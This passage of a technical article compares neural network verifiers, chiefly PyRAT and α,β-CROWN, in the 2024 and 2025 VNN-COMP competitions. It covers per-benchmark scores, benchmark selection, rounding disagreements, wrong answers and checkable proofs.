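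Nothing in the results suggests that sponsoring the competition improved PyRAT's score. In 2024, when CEA-List paid for the computing, the organisers themselves published the corrected ranking that moved PyRAT down to third. Ties between organisers and entrants can also help, because rival developers have the knowledge and motive to look for each other's mistakes. A competing team, for example, exposed Marabou's false proofs.

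The public result files and scoring programs make the arithmetic easy to check, but the verdicts are harder to check. Marabou's 200 "proved" answers looked like any others in the files. To check such an answer, an outsider has to find a counterexample or run another sound verifier on the same instance. Repeating PyRAT's original run also requires a licence from CEA.

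## Which problems can PyRAT and its rivals solve, and can their verdicts be trusted?

PyRAT solved 1,760 of the 2,387 instances in the 2024 regular track, or 74%, and α,β-CROWN solved 2,285, or 96%. Nearly all of the difference comes from four benchmarks. On the other eight, PyRAT solved 673 of 713 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 688.

### Results by benchmark in 2024

α,β-CROWN received 100 points on all twelve benchmarks, so the table gives the number of instances it solved. The columns for the other verifiers give scores, and a dash means that the verifier has no score.

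| Benchmark | Subject | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | Marabou | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | generated images of a vehicle | 21 | 21 | 100 | 61.9 | 81.0 |
| Dist Shift | distorted handwritten digits | 72 | 71 | 100 | 97.2 | 78.9 |
| LinearizeNN | aircraft taxiing | 60 | 60 | 100 | 100 | – |
| TLL Verify Bench | artificial two-input networks | 32 | 32 | 100 | 93.8 | 53.1 |
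| Metaroom | indoor images, camera movement | 100 | 98 | 99.0 | 54.1 | 93.9 |
| ACAS Xu | aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 186 | 98.9 | 88.2 | 52.2 |
| CORA | small images | 180 | 158 | 94.9 | 98.7 | 39.2 |
| Collins RUL | remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 62 | 93.5 | 100 | 100 |
| safeNLP | sentence classification | 1,080 | 1,080 | 79.9 | 0 | 30.6 |
| CIFAR100 | images in 100 classes | 200 | 149 | 61.7 | 20.1 | – |
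| TinyImageNet | images in 200 classes | 200 | 174 | 45.4 | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| NN4Sys | databases and video streaming | 194 | 194 | 27.3 | 12.4 | – |

PyRAT matched α,β-CROWN on four benchmarks and missed only two instances on ACAS Xu. Over the whole track, it finished 199.2 points behind α,β-CROWN, losing 72.7 on NN4Sys, 54.6 on TinyImageNet, 38.3 on CIFAR100, 20.1 on safeNLP, and 13.5 on the other eight benchmarks combined.

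Marabou and NNV had more trouble with large image networks. Marabou proved no property on CIFAR100 or TinyImageNet, so all its points there came from counterexamples. NNV solved two of the 200 TinyImageNet instances. It did much better on Metaroom, where images vary only as much as a tiny camera movement allows. NNV proved 90 properties on that benchmark, while Marabou proved 46.

The running times published by Brix and colleagues suggest that PyRAT scored low on TinyImageNet partly because it was slow. Twelve of its 48 proofs took more than 98 seconds, when the nominal limit was 100. α,β-CROWN proved the same 12 properties in 20 to 24 seconds each, so PyRAT probably ran out of time on others that it could have proved.

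The other reason is its search for counterexamples. PyRAT found 31, all within seven seconds, and missed 12 that Marabou found. Marabou needed at least 19 seconds for ten of those 12. PyRAT seems to have stopped searching early and spent the remaining time trying to prove properties that were false.

### Do the benchmarks favour α,β-CROWN?

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, and it proposed NN4Sys jointly with researchers at Northeastern University. PyRAT lost 199.2 points in total, 165.6 of them on these three benchmarks. It scored 866.4 out of 900 on the other nine.

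The team also removed every CIFAR100 image for which CROWN, its basic bound-propagation method, could already prove the property, and it filtered TinyImageNet similarly. This cut out points that strong verifiers would all have earned. If CIFAR100 had contained 100 more images that both PyRAT and α,β-CROWN could handle, PyRAT's score would have been 77 instead of 62. The developers of these networks had also used CROWN in training, which may make the networks better suited to CROWN's kind of bounds.

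The filter still let through instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve, 51 on CIFAR100 and 26 on TinyImageNet. NeuralSAT, from another team, also proved more properties than PyRAT, by 89 to 67 on CIFAR100 and 95 to 48 on TinyImageNet. PyRAT is therefore weak on these networks, although the selection exaggerates this weakness in the scores. The three benchmarks helped PyRAT against Marabou, because PyRAT earned 134.4 points on them and Marabou earned 57.2.

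Removing easy cases helps a benchmark distinguish between strong verifiers, but it also means PyRAT's 46% success rate on CIFAR100 doesn't estimate how often it would succeed on an ordinary image.

### How large a network can they handle?

The next table gives the share of instances solved in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 results come from Kaulen and colleagues. Many instances changed between the years, so small differences mean little.

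| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN, 2024 → 2025 | PyRAT, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 100% → 100% | 80% → 91% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 42% → 63% | 0% → 42% |
| NN4Sys | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 100% → 100% | 27% → 21% |
| CIFAR100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 75% → 65% | 46% → 43% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 87% → 88% | 40% → 52% |
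| cGAN | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% → 100% | 56% → 78% |

The number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some cGAN networks have tens of millions of parameters, but PyRAT solved every cGAN instance in both years because only five inputs vary, each within a small range. The vision transformers are about a thousand times smaller than the largest cGAN network, but all 3,072 of their inputs vary, and they contain multiplications and softmax functions, which are harder to enclose than a ReLU.

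These transformers are also much simpler than those in practical use. They have two or three layers, classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and replace one standard component with another that is easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN solved only 84 of 200 instances in 2024, and PyRAT solved none. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 125 and PyRAT 83, so PyRAT was about a year behind on this benchmark. Here too, the proposers had removed images that a simple method could verify.

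VGG16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the largest network in either year's competition. Its 18 instances allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values. Solving a single-pixel instance doesn't show that a verifier can handle small changes across a whole image, because almost all the inputs stay fixed. In 2024 α,β-CROWN settled eleven instances in about 17 seconds each, but four took more than 1,000 seconds. PyRAT proved ten properties, taking 96 to 109 seconds for each. In 2025 it solved 14 instances, one fewer than nnenum, which also ran without a graphics processor.

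In the safeNLP benchmark, verifiers check only a sentence classifier, not the language model that produces its input. That model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. The classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, then assigns the embedding to one of two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The benchmark's makers reword a sentence in many ways and draw the smallest box that contains the resulting embeddings. The verifier must then determine whether the classifier assigns every point in the box to the right class.

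A proof therefore covers every rewording whose embedding lies in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it. A counterexample is a point in the box, and it need not correspond to any sentence. In 2024, α,β-CROWN refuted 659 of the 1,080 properties, which shows that the classifier gives the wrong class somewhere in those boxes but doesn't show that it misclassifies 659 real sentences.

Two benchmarks introduced in 2025 show that small networks can also be hard to verify. SAT ReLU turns random logic puzzles into networks with at most about 35,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 instances, while PyRAT refuted all 50 false properties but proved only 9 of the 50 true ones. Relusplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it to contain more unstable ReLUs while still computing the same function. Of the 220 Relusplitter instances, α,β-CROWN solved 171 and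 PyRAT solved 77.

### Are the best methods converging?

Brix and colleagues observed in 2024 that the best verifiers seem to converge on a design that combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the observation in 2025.

PyRAT uses branch and bound, and its constrained zonotopes work much like α,β-CROWN's bounds, but it competed without a graphics processor until 2026.

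The official 2024 ranking is weak evidence that graphics processors help, because the verifiers in second to fifth place all ran without one. The corrected 2024 ranking and the 2025 ranking are stronger evidence, because the top two verifiers in each, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, used them. But a graphics processor alone is not enough, since CORA had one in 2025 and still finished behind PyRAT.

For small networks, a graphics processor brings little advantage. On ACAS Xu in 2024, nnenum usually needed one to three seconds on ordinary processors, whereas α,β-CROWN needed seven to ten, including about seven to start up. On image networks, the verifiers with the most proofs in 2024 and 2025 used graphics processors, except for a few narrow wins by verifiers on ordinary processors. Teams choose their method and machine together, so their effects cannot be separated using these results. PyRAT switched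 to a graphics processor in 2026 and again placed third, but its team had also changed its code.

### Wrong answers

The table shows how many regular-track answers the organisers marked as wrong. In 2025 they published results under two rules for checking counterexamples. The exact rule required a counterexample to violate the property when they ran it again, while the tolerant rule allowed it to miss by up to 0.000001.

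| | 2024 | 2025, exact rule | 2025, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| NNV | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 281 | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 101 | 2 | 20 |
| Marabou | 403 | – | – |
| SobolBox | – | 55 | 437 |

PyRAT also had no answers marked as wrong in 2023. The 2024 figures for NeuralSAT and CORA reflect the fault in their answer format.

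Of Marabou's 403 errors, 402 were on safeNLP. Brix and colleagues do not explain them, but the totals suggest what happened. α,β-CROWN proved 421 of the properties and refuted the other 659. Marabou correctly proved 300, refuted 375 and left three unanswered. About 120 of its penalised answers must therefore concern true properties, for which it reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The other 280 or so concern false properties, for which it either reported a false proof or supplied a counterexample that failed the check.

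A false report of a violation wastes time, but a user can catch it by running the counterexample through the network. A false proof could lead an engineer to approve an unsafe network.

### When two machines disagree about the same input

While preparing the 2025 report, the organisers found that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results.

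Rounding causes the disagreement. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven digits, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors may add a neuron's inputs in different orders. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the answer when an output lies almost exactly on the boundary of the property.

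PyRAT's two penalised answers are of this kind. On Metaroom in 2025, it reported 97 of the 100 properties as proved and the other three as refuted, while α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each refuted five. PyRAT must therefore have reported a proof for at least two properties that the others refuted. It kept all its points under the exact rule, but its score for the benchmark fell from 100 to 68.7 under the tolerant rule.

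These two PyRAT proofs of the exact property may still be correct if the counterexamples miss the boundary by less than a millionth. But the proofs would be of little practical use, because the correct label would be almost tied with another.

PyRAT can protect its own calculations against rounding errors, but this does not guarantee how a network will behave on the device that runs it. A property proved for exact arithmetic might hold by less than the device's rounding error, and so fail on the device. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stronger property. For example, if an output must stay above −0.2 and the device's rounding errors are smaller than 0.001, they can try to prove that the output stays above −0.199.

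### Checking the totals for contradictions

The published totals contain contradictions that drew no penalty. On TLL Verify Bench in 2024, PyRAT, CORA and α,β-CROWN each proved 15 properties and refuted 17. The verifier NeVer2 reported 23 as proved and 9 as refuted, and also received 100 points. If 17 of the 32 properties have valid counterexamples, at most 15 can be true, so at least eight of NeVer2's 23 "proved" answers must be wrong.

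Brix and colleagues list no penalty and give no reason. NeVer2 may have made false proofs or recorded the wrong label. With the usual penalties, NeVer2 would have scored 0 on this benchmark and dropped from sixth to seventh in the official ranking, behind CORA. PyRAT's score would not have changed.

The same check reveals a larger problem in the 2025 results. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR100 instances, while α,β-CROWN refuted 29, so they must conflict on at least 19. Under the exact rule, both verifiers kept all their points, and NNV received the top score. Under the tolerant rule, the organisers marked 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and its score fell from 100 to 0.

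NNV probably used its statistical method here, since it had no CIFAR100 score in 2024 and added that method for large networks in 2025. An error rate of one in ten is far too high for a result that counts as a proof. The correction also raised PyRAT's CIFAR100 score from 45.3 to 66.7, because each score depends on the best tool's score. The gain made up for most of the points PyRAT lost on Metaroom.

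PyRAT's totals pass this check on every benchmark in 2024 and on every benchmark except Metaroom in 2025. But the check is weak, because it detects an error only when proofs and counterexamples together outnumber the instances.

### Why agreement is not enough

Several verifiers can miss the same counterexample or share a mistake, especially as their methods become more alike. No verifier refuted any property on NN4Sys or the vision transformers in 2024 or 2025, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored 100 on both benchmarks. CIFAR100's proposers, however, kept some instances with counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to help expose unsound verifiers.

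SoundnessBench, the α,β-CROWN team's benchmark with hidden counterexamples, has known answers, and all 50 of its properties in 2025 were false. α,β-CROWN refuted all 50. NeuralSAT refuted 30 but reported 12 as proved, and CORA refuted none and reported 18 as proved. Under the exact rule, NeuralSAT and CORA still received points for these false proofs. PyRAT has no result on this benchmark, so we can't tell whether it would report false proofs or find the hidden counterexamples.

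α,β-CROWN's perfect score is less impressive than it would be on another team's benchmark, because its developers knew how the counterexamples had been hidden. SAT ReLU is a more independent test because its proposer was not on any competing team. All 59 of PyRAT's answers there were correct, and it found a counterexample for every false property.

### Proofs that others can check

A verifier could also supply a proof that a small, separate program can check. For the earlier example, y = ReLU(x) − x, the proof would record the split at x = 0 and why neither half allows y < −0.2. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every x and that the arithmetic is right. It can use exact fractions, so that it does not accept a false proof caused by rounding errors in the verifier. For a large network, the proof may contain thousands of cases, which take time to store and check.

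Kaulen and colleagues cite recent work on checkable proofs, including papers by members of the NeuralSAT, Marabou and CORA teams. These proofs would be particularly useful for PyRAT because outsiders could check them without seeing its closed source code. Checking a proof would still not account for rounding errors on the device that runs the network, or show whether the property describes what users need.
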